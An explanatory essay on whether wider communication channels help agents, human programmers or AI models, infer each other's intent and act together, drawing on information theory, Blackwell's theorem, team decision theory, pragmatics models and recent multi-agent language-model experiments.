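# Does more communication bandwidth between agents improve mutual understanding and joint action?

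## The claim in three steps, and what bandwidth means

Communication bandwidth is the amount of information that agents can pass to one another in a given time or exchange. An agent here is anyone or anything that chooses and acts, such as a person or an AI model working on a task. Many people expect agents who can already talk to understand each other's intent better, and act together better, if they can exchange more information. Designers of brain interfaces (including Elon Musk), systems that combine several AI models, and software for teams all make some version of this claim. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI programmers working in pairs, suggests screen sharing as a way to expand the bandwidth between them. For human teams, the idea goes back at least to Richard Daft and Robert Lengel's 1986 work on the "richness" of different media. *CollabSim* (Chen,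 Sun and colleagues, 2026) used that work as one model for its experiments on AI teams.

Suppose two programmers, Ruth and Dan, are working on the same program. Ruth has to make it keep a backup whenever the user saves a document, and Dan has to make it compress saved documents. Both jobs require changes to the same file, mostly to the same few lines. Each programmer works on a private copy of the file, and the two copies have to be merged at the end. Ruth and Dan can send each other text messages. They could equally be two AI coding agents.

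Intent covers what an agent is trying to bring about (its goal) and how it means to do so (its plan). Dan's goal is smaller files, and his plan might be to compress the document after the backup code has run. Ruth can know the goal and still get the plan wrong, and the plan is usually what matters when two edits have to merge. A belief is what Dan takes to be true, for instance that Ruth is putting her code at the top of the function. If she isn't, his plan may fail even if she has understood it completely. A commitment is a plan that Dan has told Ruth he will keep to, so that she can build on it. He may change other plans without telling anyone, but if he does that with a commitment, Ruth's code may break.

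Joint action means actions by two or more agents whose result depends on how the actions fit together. Ruth's and Dan's edits may each work alone, but the merged program may still produce backups that it cannot open. Joint action is usually measured against the joint optimum, which is the best total result the agents could reach if one mind knew everything they know and chose for all of them. If each of the two features is worth 5 points when it works, the joint optimum is 10, and a merged program in which only the backups work scores 50%.

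### Three steps

The claim runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. A wider channel delivers more information that bears on the decision.
2. That information improves inference about intent.
3. Better inference improves joint action.

Say Ruth and Dan get a new tool that allows messages ten times as long. Step 1 fails if Dan fills the extra space with progress reports and never mentions where the compression code will go. Step 2 fails if he pastes in his whole draft and Ruth misreads it. Step 3 fails if she reads it correctly but has no time left to change her own code, or prefers her own design. The merged program could also improve without any gain in understanding, because Dan could send finished code for both features and Ruth could copy it in. So a better merged program does not prove that the programmers understood each other.

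Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, divide the problem similarly for teams of language models. They ask whether a type of message can hold the information a decision needs, whether the sender picks out the relevant part, and whether the recipient uses it correctly. In one of their examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered. If the agents exchange only their estimates of whether the two match, each must report 50% whatever it has seen. They would learn nothing more by reporting that figure to twenty decimal places, but naming the connectors would tell them whether the two match. In a version that also included capacities and temperatures, pooling the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and passing on the specifications gave 60.

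That is a failure at step 1. Chu and Shen also found something like a failure at step 2. They gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and had it look up one of them. It got 22 of 25 cases right. With the same prompts and a larger allowance for reasoning, it got all 25, so the message had contained the answers it missed. This only partly parallels step 2, since the model was looking up a fact and didn't have to infer a partner's intent.

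### Opening a channel and widening one

The claim is about widening a channel, such as raising the limit on two programmers' messages from 50 words to 500. Much of the evidence that people cite for it is about opening a channel, such as giving a message tool to programmers who had none. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on AI agents that develop their own signals by trial and error, and noted that the vast majority of recent papers showed that adding a channel raised the agents' reward. That is good evidence that the agents made some use of the channel, but it doesn't show what a channel twice as wide would have done.

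The gain from opening can be very large. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of language models buy from a shared stock of resources to complete private projects. If the two together ordered more than the stock held, neither got anything. Yao and colleagues scored each pair by its share of the joint optimum. When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could not talk reached 18.0% on average, and pairs that could send up to five messages each reached 63.2%. With fully compatible goals the figures were 56.8% and 87.2%. (An average share can hide a good deal. In the high-conflict games with messages, only 33.0% of rounds actually reached the optimum.)

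Even a very narrow channel can greatly increase cooperation. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a four-player game in which each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone chooses the hare, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3. Before choosing, each player broadcasts a single word. Yao and colleagues report that a one-word channel raised cooperation in this kind of game from 0% to 48.3%. One word is enough to state a player's choice, which is all the other players need to know.

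*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents that already had a usable channel. Its AI buyers and sellers normally exchanged numerical offers along with messages in words. Removing the messages and leaving only the offers reduced agreement and efficiency modestly and made bargaining slightly longer. Agents with a structured design, running on the strongest models, still reached 98.3% efficiency. The messages did affect who got the better deal, though in different directions for different companies' models. Because these games differ from the ones above, the small loss here and the large gains there do not measure how quickly the returns to bandwidth diminish. They do show why a gain over agents with no communication does not establish that widening an existing channel would help.

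### Measuring bandwidth in bits

The standard unit comes from the engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a message by the number of alternatives from which the sender selects it. One choice between two equally likely alternatives is one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives. Suppose Dan has three things to decide: whether to compress before or after the backup, which of two formats to use, and whether to write a new function or extend the old one. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans. If all eight are equally likely from where Ruth stands, telling her which one he has chosen takes

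log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

A channel's capacity is the most it can carry, which may be well above what anyone sends through it. Shannon's example was a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which can carry up to five bits. A machine that sends ten symbols a second therefore has a capacity of 50 bits a second, even if the operator is typing the same letter over and over.

For language models, researchers usually count tokens instead. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Tokens are easy to count but hard to convert into bits. A model that chooses each token from a list of 131,072 could in principle send 17 bits per token, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072, but ordinary sentences carry far fewer. Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines roughly half of what people write, so a reader could guess much of it. Doubling a token limit therefore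 doubles the maximum amount of information a message can carry, but may increase the amount it actually carries by much less.

Shannon also set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", so three bits about Dan's lunch count the same as three bits about his plan. Two other quantities from the same theory help tell these apart.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when only one outcome is possible, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. If Ruth considers eight plans equally likely, her uncertainty is three bits. If she already gives one plan a 50% chance and splits the rest evenly among the other seven, it is about 2.4 bits, because she has less left to find out.

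Scholarpedia's *Mutual information* explains mutual information as the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. In symbols, it is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If Dan's message always names the format and nothing else, Ruth is left with four plans instead of eight. Her uncertainty drops from three bits to two, so the message carries one bit about his plan. But Ruth may only need to know whether compression comes before or after the backup to write her own code, and the message carries zero bits about that. Step 1 therefore refers to information that bears on the decision.

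Mutual information between a message and the sender's plan also doesn't show whether the recipient uses the message. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games with a message channel and measured the mutual information between each agent's message and its own next action. Some agents sent messages that predicted their next action, but their partners ignored them. The researchers call a message's link to the sender's behavior "positive signaling" and its effect on the recipient "positive listening", and recommend measuring the two separately.

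### What can change while bandwidth stays the same

Latency is the delay between sending a message and receiving it. If Dan's three bits reach Ruth an hour after she has finished, the channel has carried as much information as if they had arrived in time. She needs a shorter delay rather than more bandwidth.

A turn is one agent's uninterrupted contribution to an exchange. Ruth and Dan could use a 600-word allowance on one long message each or on a dozen short ones, but only the short ones let Ruth ask a question and get an answer. Chu and Shen tested this with a fixed limit of 64 tokens. One agent had a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry it needed. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the question, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the question came first, it was right in all 100. The advantage disappeared once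 the agent with the manual could send all of it in a compact code, so the extra turns were making up for an inefficient format.

More turns do not always help either. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyzed a game in which two agents hold alternate pieces of a hidden sequence and take turns sending messages. If a message can only name the action the speaker currently favors, under the weights they chose every message repeats the first, whatever the rest of the sequence contains. In a three-piece version, the final choice differs from the best available one a quarter of the time. If a message can instead give an exact probability, each turn adds information from one more piece, and the agents end with the best possible forecast. Extra turns therefore help in this game only when the messages are wide enough, though Shi and colleagues add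 that the benefit of wider messages can vanish when the probabilities are biased.

The number of agents is also separate from bandwidth. Two programmers have one link between them, while ten have 45. Each of the ten has nine colleagues to keep track of, even if the bandwidth of each link is unchanged.

The last factor is whether an agent can see its partner's work. If Ruth can watch Dan's screen, she learns about his plan without his sending anything. It is better to treat this separately from bandwidth, because Dan does not have to choose what to tell her or remember to tell her, although the proposal for screen sharing counts it as more bandwidth. Chen and colleagues varied the two separately in a task where a guide describes a route and a follower draws it. With basic agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the drawings scored 0.52 out of 1 for accuracy when the pair could only talk. A cap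 of six words per message left the score about the same, at 0.55. Letting the guide see the drawing raised it to 0.98. Two of the other three models also improved when the guide could see the drawing, but by less, and the third got worse.

The six-word cap also led the GPT-5.5 pair to send 43 messages instead of 12, which made up for some of the lost length. A limit on message length therefore restricts total communication less than it appears to, unless the experimenter also fixes how many messages the agents may send.

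## Why an ideal team never loses from a wider channel, and when it stops gaining

The strongest argument for more bandwidth is purely logical. Suppose the limit on Ruth's and Dan's messages rises from 50 words to 500. They can still do everything they could do before, because they can keep sending 50 words. If Dan writes more, Ruth can read the first 50 words and ignore the rest. So the best result they can reach with 500 words is at least as good as with 50, and it may be better if something useful didn't fit in 50.

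In symbols, let V(b) be the best average result a team can get with b bits. Every strategy that fits into b bits also fits into b + 1, so the team is choosing from a larger set that includes the old one, and

V(b + 1) ≥ V(b).

This concerns the best result available, and a real team may get less. It also depends on five premises.

- The agents share a goal. If Dan secretly preferred his own design to a working program, Ruth could not rely on what he wrote, and he could use the extra space to mislead her.
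- Messages are free and arrive at once. In practice Dan needs time to write 500 words, and Ruth may have finished her code before he sends them.
- The agents agree on what messages mean. If Dan and Ruth understand "after the backup" differently, he can repeat it ten times without helping her.
- The agents can process any amount of information. Ignoring something is not really free, since Ruth usually has to read a paragraph to find out that she didn't need it, and in a large group the reading alone can become too much.
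- The agents already know the best strategy for the channel they have, and each knows that the other will follow it.

People and language models rarely meet all five, but the ideal case gives an upper limit on what bandwidth can do for a team and a way to calculate when extra bandwidth stops helping.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for a single decision-maker. He called a source an "experiment", meaning anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world, such as a medical test or a message from Dan. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can attain with the first any expected losses attainable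 with the second.

Nobody can check every possible decision problem, but there is a test that uses only the signals. Suppose Ruth needs a meeting room, and exactly one of four is free, with each equally likely. Dan can see the booking screen, but Ruth can't, and she has time to try only one room. On a clear phone line she hears the room he names, while on a bad line she hears the right room 70% of the time and each of the three wrong rooms 10% of the time.

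With the clear line, Ruth could imitate the bad one by taking the room Dan names and, 30% of the time, swapping it for one of the other three at random. Statisticians call this random reworking a garbling. She can therefore achieve anything on the clear line that she could achieve on the bad one. She reaches the free room at most 70% of the time with the bad line and every time with the clear one.

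Blackwell proved in 1951 that a signal is always at least as informative as any garbling of it. The converse is that if one signal is at least as good in every decision problem, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell proved that too, but only for worlds with two possible states, and noted that the general case was open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. In its modern form, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets it out, the theorem makes three conditions equivalent:

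1. Signal B is a garbling of signal A.
2. Every strategy that is achievable with B is achievable with A.
3. Every decision-maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability finds A at least as good as B, whatever the decision and whatever they believed beforehand.

*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies this framework to groups of agents. It writes the last condition as ω(σ′) ≤ ω(σ), where σ′ is a garbling of σ and ω is the average value of acting as well as possible on a signal.

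The theorem supports the claim about bandwidth, but it ranks signals by what they contain and leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose rooms 1 and 2 are upstairs and rooms 3 and 4 are downstairs. Dan could use one bit to tell Ruth which floor the free room is on, or whether its number is odd or even. Neither message is a garbling of the other, and both raise her chance of finding the room to 50%. If she only had to decide which floor to wait on, the message about the floor would give her the answer, while the other wouldn't help. Twenty bits about the furniture would take far more bandwidth than either message but do less to help her find the room.

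So a wider channel is better in Blackwell's sense only if its messages still include all the information the narrow channel carried. An ideal team can always ensure this. But if Dan replaces a one-word message with a page that leaves the word out, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Ruth will do at least as well.

### From one decision-maker to a team

Ruth and Dan each see part of the situation and each have to act, usually more than once. Pynadath and Tambe built a general model of such teams in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011, first published in 2002). In each round, every agent observes something, sends a message, updates its beliefs from the messages it receives, and then acts. The team shares a single reward that depends on the state of the world and everyone's actions, minus any penalty for sending messages.

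They proved a team version of the argument above. If sending messages carries no penalty and each agent can send its whole observation, then doing so is at least as good as any other policy, including silence and lying. The proof works by imitation, much as Ruth imitated the bad phone line. Suppose the pair do well when Dan names only the floor. If he names the room instead, Ruth can use the rule he would have followed to work out which floor he would have named, and then do exactly what she would have done. The team loses nothing, and she may now see a better option.

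The proof uses most of the five premises. Messages arrive instantly and without error, the agents remember everything, and they all want the same thing. The model is also common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, Ruth couldn't reconstruct the message Dan would have sent.

Once the agents share all their observations, the team is equivalent to one agent that sees them all and chooses every action. The joint optimum is the best result that agent can achieve, so an ideal team with free and complete communication always reaches it.

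Free communication also makes the best strategy easier to find. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein 2011, first published in 2004) gives the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. They can't see each other, and their moves sometimes fail. Without messages, each robot's plan has to cover every sequence of observations it might make. A robot with |A| actions, |Ω| possible observations and T steps has |A| raised to the power |Ω|ᵀ possible plans. With two actions and two observations, that is 256 plans for three steps and about 4.3 billion for five. A planner then has to match one robot's plans against the other's.

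Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work of solving them grows with their size. For a problem in P, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For one in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. For one in PSPACE, the memory grows that slowly, though the time may not. For one in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially long. Pynadath and Tambe showed that the problem of finding the best team strategy falls among the hardest in these classes:

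| What the agents can observe | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole situation | P | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the whole situation | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even together, they see only part of it | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

The gain is largest when the agents together see everything but no single agent does. If every agent sees everything, or none sees anything, they have nothing to tell each other. Pynadath and Tambe point out that even a problem in P can be impractical to solve, because the computation grows with the number of possible states of the world, which may be enormous.

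When messages have a cost, communication no longer makes planning easier in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that the planner must still consider all the plans in which nobody sends anything, because a message may cost more than it is worth. Simple rules can help in practice. In STEAM, a teamwork system that Pynadath and Tambe analyzed, an agent that sees the team has reached its goal announces this only if the expected loss from miscoordination exceeds the cost of the message. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the others will carry on needlessly and lose the team 50 points, the agent makes the announcement only if it costs less than 5 points. Pynadath and Tambe found that this rule still produces too many messages in a significant range of situations.

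Goldman and Zilberstein also asked what the agents should send. If their observations together reveal the whole situation and every message costs the same, then no language is better than simply reporting what one has just observed. Commitments and instructions add nothing. (If shorter messages are cheaper, a robot may do better to send only one of its two coordinates.)

The agents in this model never need to tell each other what they intend. They settle their strategy before they start, so once the robots have exchanged positions, each can calculate the other's next move. The theorems therefore prove the last step of the three-step claim, that free communication can improve joint action, but they assume the middle step, in which agents infer each other's intent. Ruth and Dan usually haven't agreed in advance on what each will do in every possible situation, so it helps for Dan to tell Ruth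 his plan.

### How many bits a decision needs

In the example of the four meeting rooms, the gains end at two bits. With no message, Ruth guesses a room and is right 25% of the time. With one bit, Dan can name the floor, and she is right 50% of the time. With two bits, he can name the room, and she is always right. A third bit lets him mention the projector, but it can't make her choice any more accurate.

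No code can beat 50% with one bit per meeting. Ruth can receive only two different messages and goes to one room for each, so she can reach at most two of the four rooms. In general, the best success rate with b bits is 2ᵇ/4, up to a maximum of 100%.

The second bit adds more than the first, 50 percentage points against 25. With eight rooms, the rates for zero to three bits would be 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Returns to bandwidth can therefore rise with each bit and then stop completely, rather than fall gradually. Someone who had measured only the first bit could not tell from the scores when the gains would stop.

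This also means Dan can do better by spreading his bits unevenly. Suppose he knows which room is free for each of two meetings and can send two bits in total. If he spends one bit on each meeting, Ruth finds half the rooms on average. If he spends both on the first meeting, she is certain to find that room and has a 25% chance of finding the second, which averages 62.5%.

Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, found the exact limit for long runs of such decisions. In their simplest case, chance fixes one agent's action X, and the other agent has to choose an action Y that fits it. They specify how often each combination of X and Y should occur, and ask how many bits per action the first agent must send. The answer is the mutual information between the two actions:

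R ≥ I(X;Y).

In the room example, X is the free room and Y is the room Ruth tries. If she must always be right, the mutual information is the full two bits. If she chooses rooms without regard to which is free, it is zero, and she needs no messages. With one bit per meeting, the formula allows a success rate of about 81%, compared with 50% from the same bandwidth before. But to achieve this, Dan has to see a long series of bookings before he sends anything, and both of them have to use a complicated code. Cuff and colleagues' limit is what an ideal team can achieve over time, so a pair with one urgent meeting cannot reach it.

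The formula also shows that the required bandwidth depends on the kind of coordination, and that choosing different jobs can take much less than choosing the same one. Suppose there are k jobs, Dan gets one at random, and Ruth has to pick a different one. Cuff and colleagues show that she needs only log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits per assignment. With four jobs that is about 0.42 bits, compared with two bits if she had to pick the same job as Dan. With 100 jobs it is about 0.014 bits, compared with 6.6.

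The benefit of extra bandwidth also depends on which link gets it. Suppose three programmers must each take a different one of three jobs, and Dan's is assigned at random. Dan can message Ruth, and Ruth can message Priya. According to Cuff and colleagues, the link from Dan to Ruth needs about 1.58 bits per assignment, because his message has to settle two other people's jobs. The link from Ruth to Priya needs only about 0.58. If Dan's link is too narrow, extra bandwidth between Ruth and Priya can't make up for it.

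All of these requirements arise because chance assigns something after the team has made its plans, and an ideal team needs bandwidth only for what it could not have settled in advance. Cuff and colleagues show that when no agent's action is assigned from outside, the agents can produce any joint pattern of actions without sending messages. The agents agree on a rule beforehand and apply it to something they can all see, such as the time on a clock.

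### Sending blind and asking first

Suppose Dan has a manual with K yes-or-no entries, and Ruth needs one of them, but he does not know which. If only he can send, and she must be certain of the right answer, he needs K bits, because each of the 2ᴷ possible manuals needs its own message. If two manuals produced the same message, Ruth would give the same answer for an entry on which they differ, and she would be wrong for one of the manuals. Tolerating a few errors does not help much, since the number of bits still grows in proportion to K.

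If Ruth can ask first, she needs log₂ K bits (rounded up) to name the entry, and Dan needs one bit to answer. For a manual of 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits instead of 1,024. An 11-bit channel from Dan to Ruth only could carry 11 of the entries, and she would have to guess the other 1,013. Letting Ruth ask therefore helps more here than a very large increase in one-way bandwidth.

Both figures are classical results in communication complexity, the study of how many bits people or machines must exchange to compute something together. Chu and Shen used them as benchmarks for language models. Most of their tests used 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

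In their test with a 64-token limit, sending blind gave 74 correct answers out of 100. A fixed program chose the entries and fitted seven into the message in a plain numbered format, but these included the right one in only 29 cases. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, the whole manual fitted and both models got all 100 cases right. Asking first had already achieved that score with messages that came to about 28 tokens, so widening the channel could not improve the score once the pair could ask.

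### What language models do with enough bandwidth

Chu and Shen use "sufficiency" to describe whether a type of message can hold the needed information. They measure a format's loss as the difference between the uncertainty about the right answer that remains after agents share accurate probabilities and the uncertainty that remains after they share all their evidence. In the example of the two connectors, the loss is one bit, which is all the information needed to determine the answer.

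In another of their tasks, agents lose nothing by sharing probabilities instead of raw readings. Three agents each read an instrument that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty. If all three instruments indicate a fault, each agent reports 70%, and multiplying the odds gives 343 to 27, or about 93%, the same figure the raw readings would give. If the agents have also seen a shared inspection, the method needs a correction, because each agent's probability already includes the inspection and multiplying counts it three times. Chu and Shen scored predictions on a measure where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.69. With a shared inspection that was right 75% of the time, the uncorrected method scored 0.64 and the corrected one 0.40.

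They then varied the predicted loss across nine versions of a sensor task and compared it with how much worse the 27-billion-parameter model actually did when the agents exchanged probabilities. The prediction was never off by more than about 0.03 bits. The theory therefore predicts the loss from a format well when the model makes few mistakes of its own. The smaller model made many more mistakes, including invalid answers when it had all the evidence, and its results followed the theory much less closely.

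"Selection" is whether the sender picks out the relevant evidence. In the connector task with added capacities and temperatures, passing on the specifications had given 60 correct answers out of 60. But when the agents took turns choosing which specifications to send, with a shared limit of 64 tokens, the larger model got 53 right and the smaller one 50. The mistake lay in the instructions, which advised the first speaker to send no more than two facts. It had 21 tokens, and its three relevant facts would have taken only 19, but it often left out the required temperature. When each agent instead had 32 tokens and chose facts independently, both models got all 60 right.

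The models also left some of their bandwidth unused. In the manual task, when the question was still unknown, their instructions allowed them to send up to five entries. The larger model sent 4.9 on average and the smaller one 2.8, while the fixed program sent seven. The needed entry got through in 19 of 100 cases with the larger model and 10 of 100 with the smaller one. An ideal sender would have filled the message, since every entry was equally likely to be needed.

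"Utilization" is whether the recipient uses the information correctly, and here the premise of unlimited processing fails. The 1,024-entry manual fitted into roughly 240 tokens in a compact code, at about four bits per token, but the larger model still got three of 25 lookups wrong. Those errors disappeared when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning allowance from 4,096 tokens to 32,768; a longer message could not have fixed them.

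Short messages can also take a lot of processing to produce. For the same manual, asking first took about 28 tokens of messages but about 42,600 tokens in total, mostly for reasoning. Sending the whole manual took about 244 tokens of messages and 5,100 in total, though with the three errors. The ideal model doesn't count processing, so a team in it would have no reason to prefer sending the whole manual, but a company that pays for every token might.

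### When agents have to learn the code

The last of the five premises is that the agents already know the best strategy. Many artificial agents instead start with no shared code and have to learn one by trial and error. A wider channel gives them more possible codes to search.

In the room example, Dan needs a rule that assigns a message to each of the four rooms, and Ruth needs a rule that assigns a room to each message. With two possible messages there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules. With four messages there are 65,536, and with eight there are about 268 million. The best result with four messages is already 100%, so eight cannot improve it.

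But a larger search is not always harder. With four messages, 24 pairs of rules work perfectly, or about one in 2,700. With eight, about 430,000 do, or one in 624, because Dan is less likely to use the same message for two rooms. Someone picking rules at random would therefore do better with the wider channel. A wider channel is difficult for a learner because Ruth has to find out what each message means separately. If Dan tries eight messages equally often instead of four, she sees each one half as many times.

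Learners can also fail to use a channel at all. Lowe and colleagues found that agents sent informative messages their partners ignored, and traced this to the task and the design of the agents' networks, which can produce such messages as a by-product. To test whether a partner is listening, they recommend changing a message while holding everything else fixed, and measuring whether the partner's behavior changes. Their experiments did not vary the width of the channel, but they show that learners may stop well short of the best strategy it allows.

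More recent work tries to train agents to use bandwidth well. In the 2026 paper *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, agents that learned to send compressed messages over a limited channel succeeded in 38.75% of trials, against 13.75% for agents with no communication. Opening a channel produced a large gain, but this comparison doesn't measure how much a wider one would have added.

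Learned messages may also work badly when the bandwidth changes. An ideal team would switch to the best code for whatever bandwidth it had. Agents trained to send long messages may put something essential at the end, where a narrower channel would cut it off. In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to inspect objects and map their surroundings when only the first part of each message might arrive. Their method rewards messages whose opening is useful by itself. On average, it performed about as well as other methods, but it was more reliable when bandwidth was tightest.

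Language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent a code, but they still have to settle on a good way to use the channel. The smaller Qwen model sometimes did this worse when it had more space. When it had to ask for an entry in the manual, it sent an empty message in 1 of 100 cases at a limit of 64 tokens, in 4 at 256 tokens, and in 6 at 1,024. Chu and Shen report that the final reader often guessed with complete confidence when the question was missing. These are small numbers from single runs, and the larger model sent its question every time at all three limits. But an ideal team could not have got worse, because it could have kept sending the same short question.

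A designer can restore some of that protection by keeping the old way of communicating as a fallback and adopting a longer format only after it has done better in tests.

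## How a listener infers intent from a message

Ruth and Dan haven't settled their strategy in advance, as an ideal team would have, so Ruth has to work out Dan's plan from what he writes and what she sees him do (step 2 of the claim). She can infer more than Dan wrote, even from a very short message.

Researchers usually model this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. To use it, Ruth needs a prior, meaning how likely she thinks each plan is before Dan sends anything. She also needs a model of Dan, meaning how likely he would be to send this message under each plan. For a plan g and a message m,

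P(g | m) = P(m | g) P(g) / Σ P(m | g′) P(g′),

where the sum runs over every plan g′ that he might have.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that Dan will compress the document after her backup code has run, and a 30% chance that he will do it before. He writes, "Where do you store the path of the backup?" She thinks he would ask this 80% of the time if he meant to compress after, and 10% of the time if he meant to compress before. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for "after" and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for "before", so her belief in "after" rises to 0.56/0.59, or about 95%, even though Dan hasn't mentioned compression.

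Ruth's belief changes because Dan was eight times as likely to ask this question under one plan as under the other. The formula doesn't include the length of the message. If Dan had sent 500 words that he would have written under either plan, Ruth would still be at 70% after reading them.

### Words the speaker could have used

Ruth's estimates of 80% and 10% were guesses. The rational speech act model replaces such guesses with the assumption that speakers choose words to be informative. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model with a simple game.

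Say Dan wants Ruth to add an icon to the program. It could be a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and she considers all three equally likely. He can send one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and he sends "blue".

A literal listener only rules out the icons that the word doesn't fit, so the blue square and the blue circle are each 50% likely.

A listener can do better by asking what Dan would have sent for each object he might want. Frank and Goodman assume that a speaker chooses among the words that fit an object in proportion to how specific they are, so a word that fits one object gets twice the weight of a word that fits two. If Dan wanted the circle, he would therefore be twice as likely to send "circle" as "blue". If he wanted the blue square, he would be equally likely to send "blue" or "square", because each word fits two objects.

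| Dan wants | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Ruth now applies Bayes' rule to the column for "blue", whose probabilities take into account the words Dan could have sent instead. The probability of the square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%, and the probability of the circle is 40%.

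The prior can outweigh this inference. If Ruth had initially given the circle a 60% probability and each square 20%, hearing "blue" would raise the circle to 67%. That is lower than the 75% a literal listener would reach, but the circle would still be her best guess.

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the general form of the speaker's rule:

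P(w | r) ∝ exp(α [log L(r | w) − C(w)]).

Here L(r | w) is the probability that a literal listener would pick object r on hearing word w, and C(w) is the effort it takes to say w. α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best word. The table uses α = 1 and assumes every word takes the same effort.

### Trading a better model for a second word

Before Dan sent anything, Ruth's uncertainty was log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A literal listener who hears "blue" has 1 bit left. Ruth's reasoning about Dan gives her 60/40 odds, which leaves 0.97 bits, only 0.03 fewer than the literal listener has. If Dan can send a second word, he writes "blue square" and removes the remaining uncertainty, so a third word would add no information.

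When Dan chooses his words as in the table, a literal listener picks the right icon 72% of the time across all three icons, and a listener who reasons about Dan does so 78% of the time. With two words, both listeners reach 100%.

Ruth can infer more from each word if Dan chooses his words more reliably and she knows it. With α = 4, she assigns the square a probability of 89% after hearing "blue", which leaves 0.49 bits of uncertainty. If he always picks the most informative word, he never uses "blue" for the circle, and one word is enough to identify any of the three icons. A better model of the speaker and a wider channel are therefore partial substitutes, so a pair that has one gains less from adding the other.

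But "blue" is less safe than "blue square," which works whatever Dan's habits are. If he actually picks any true word at random, "blue" is as likely for the circle as for the square, and Ruth's extra confidence is a mistake.

Engineers who design robot networks also shorten messages by relying on the receiver to infer the rest. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Semantic Communication for Collective Autonomous Agents* that a sender can leave out whatever the receiver can reliably reconstruct from shared context. A robot that needs help moving something could send only the instruction to lift together, and the others would work out their own positions and forces from what they can see and carry.

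In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) measured how much communication a team can omit. Their agents had to cross a road junction without seeing each other. They succeeded 99.3% of the time when they communicated at every step, and 98.3% when trained to communicate about 28% as much. This doesn't prove that the agents inferred what the missing messages would have contained, since many of those messages may have been unnecessary. Karten and colleagues also cite earlier research in which sharing a goal helped teams of people and agents more than sharing other kinds of information.

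### Whether people reason this way

Frank and Goodman tested their model by asking three groups of people to place bets. The first group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. To measure the prior, the second group was told that the speaker had used an unknown word and bet on which object it meant. The third group heard a real word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners.

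Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, pointed out that most of those trials didn't test the reasoning. In some, the word fitted only one object, and in others, no amount of reasoning could separate the candidates. Only about 17% resembled the case of the blue square. The team repeated the experiment with 3,374 people and compared the model with a simpler one, in which listeners use only the word's literal meaning and how much each object stands out.

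Speakers again chose informative words. When the target was the only object of its shape but shared its color with another, 94% of speakers named the shape. Listeners mostly did not use this information. When reasoning about the speaker could have identified the object, listeners chose the object it favored 49% of the time after hearing a color word and 46% of the time after hearing a shape word. Across all trials, the simpler model fitted listeners' choices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87.

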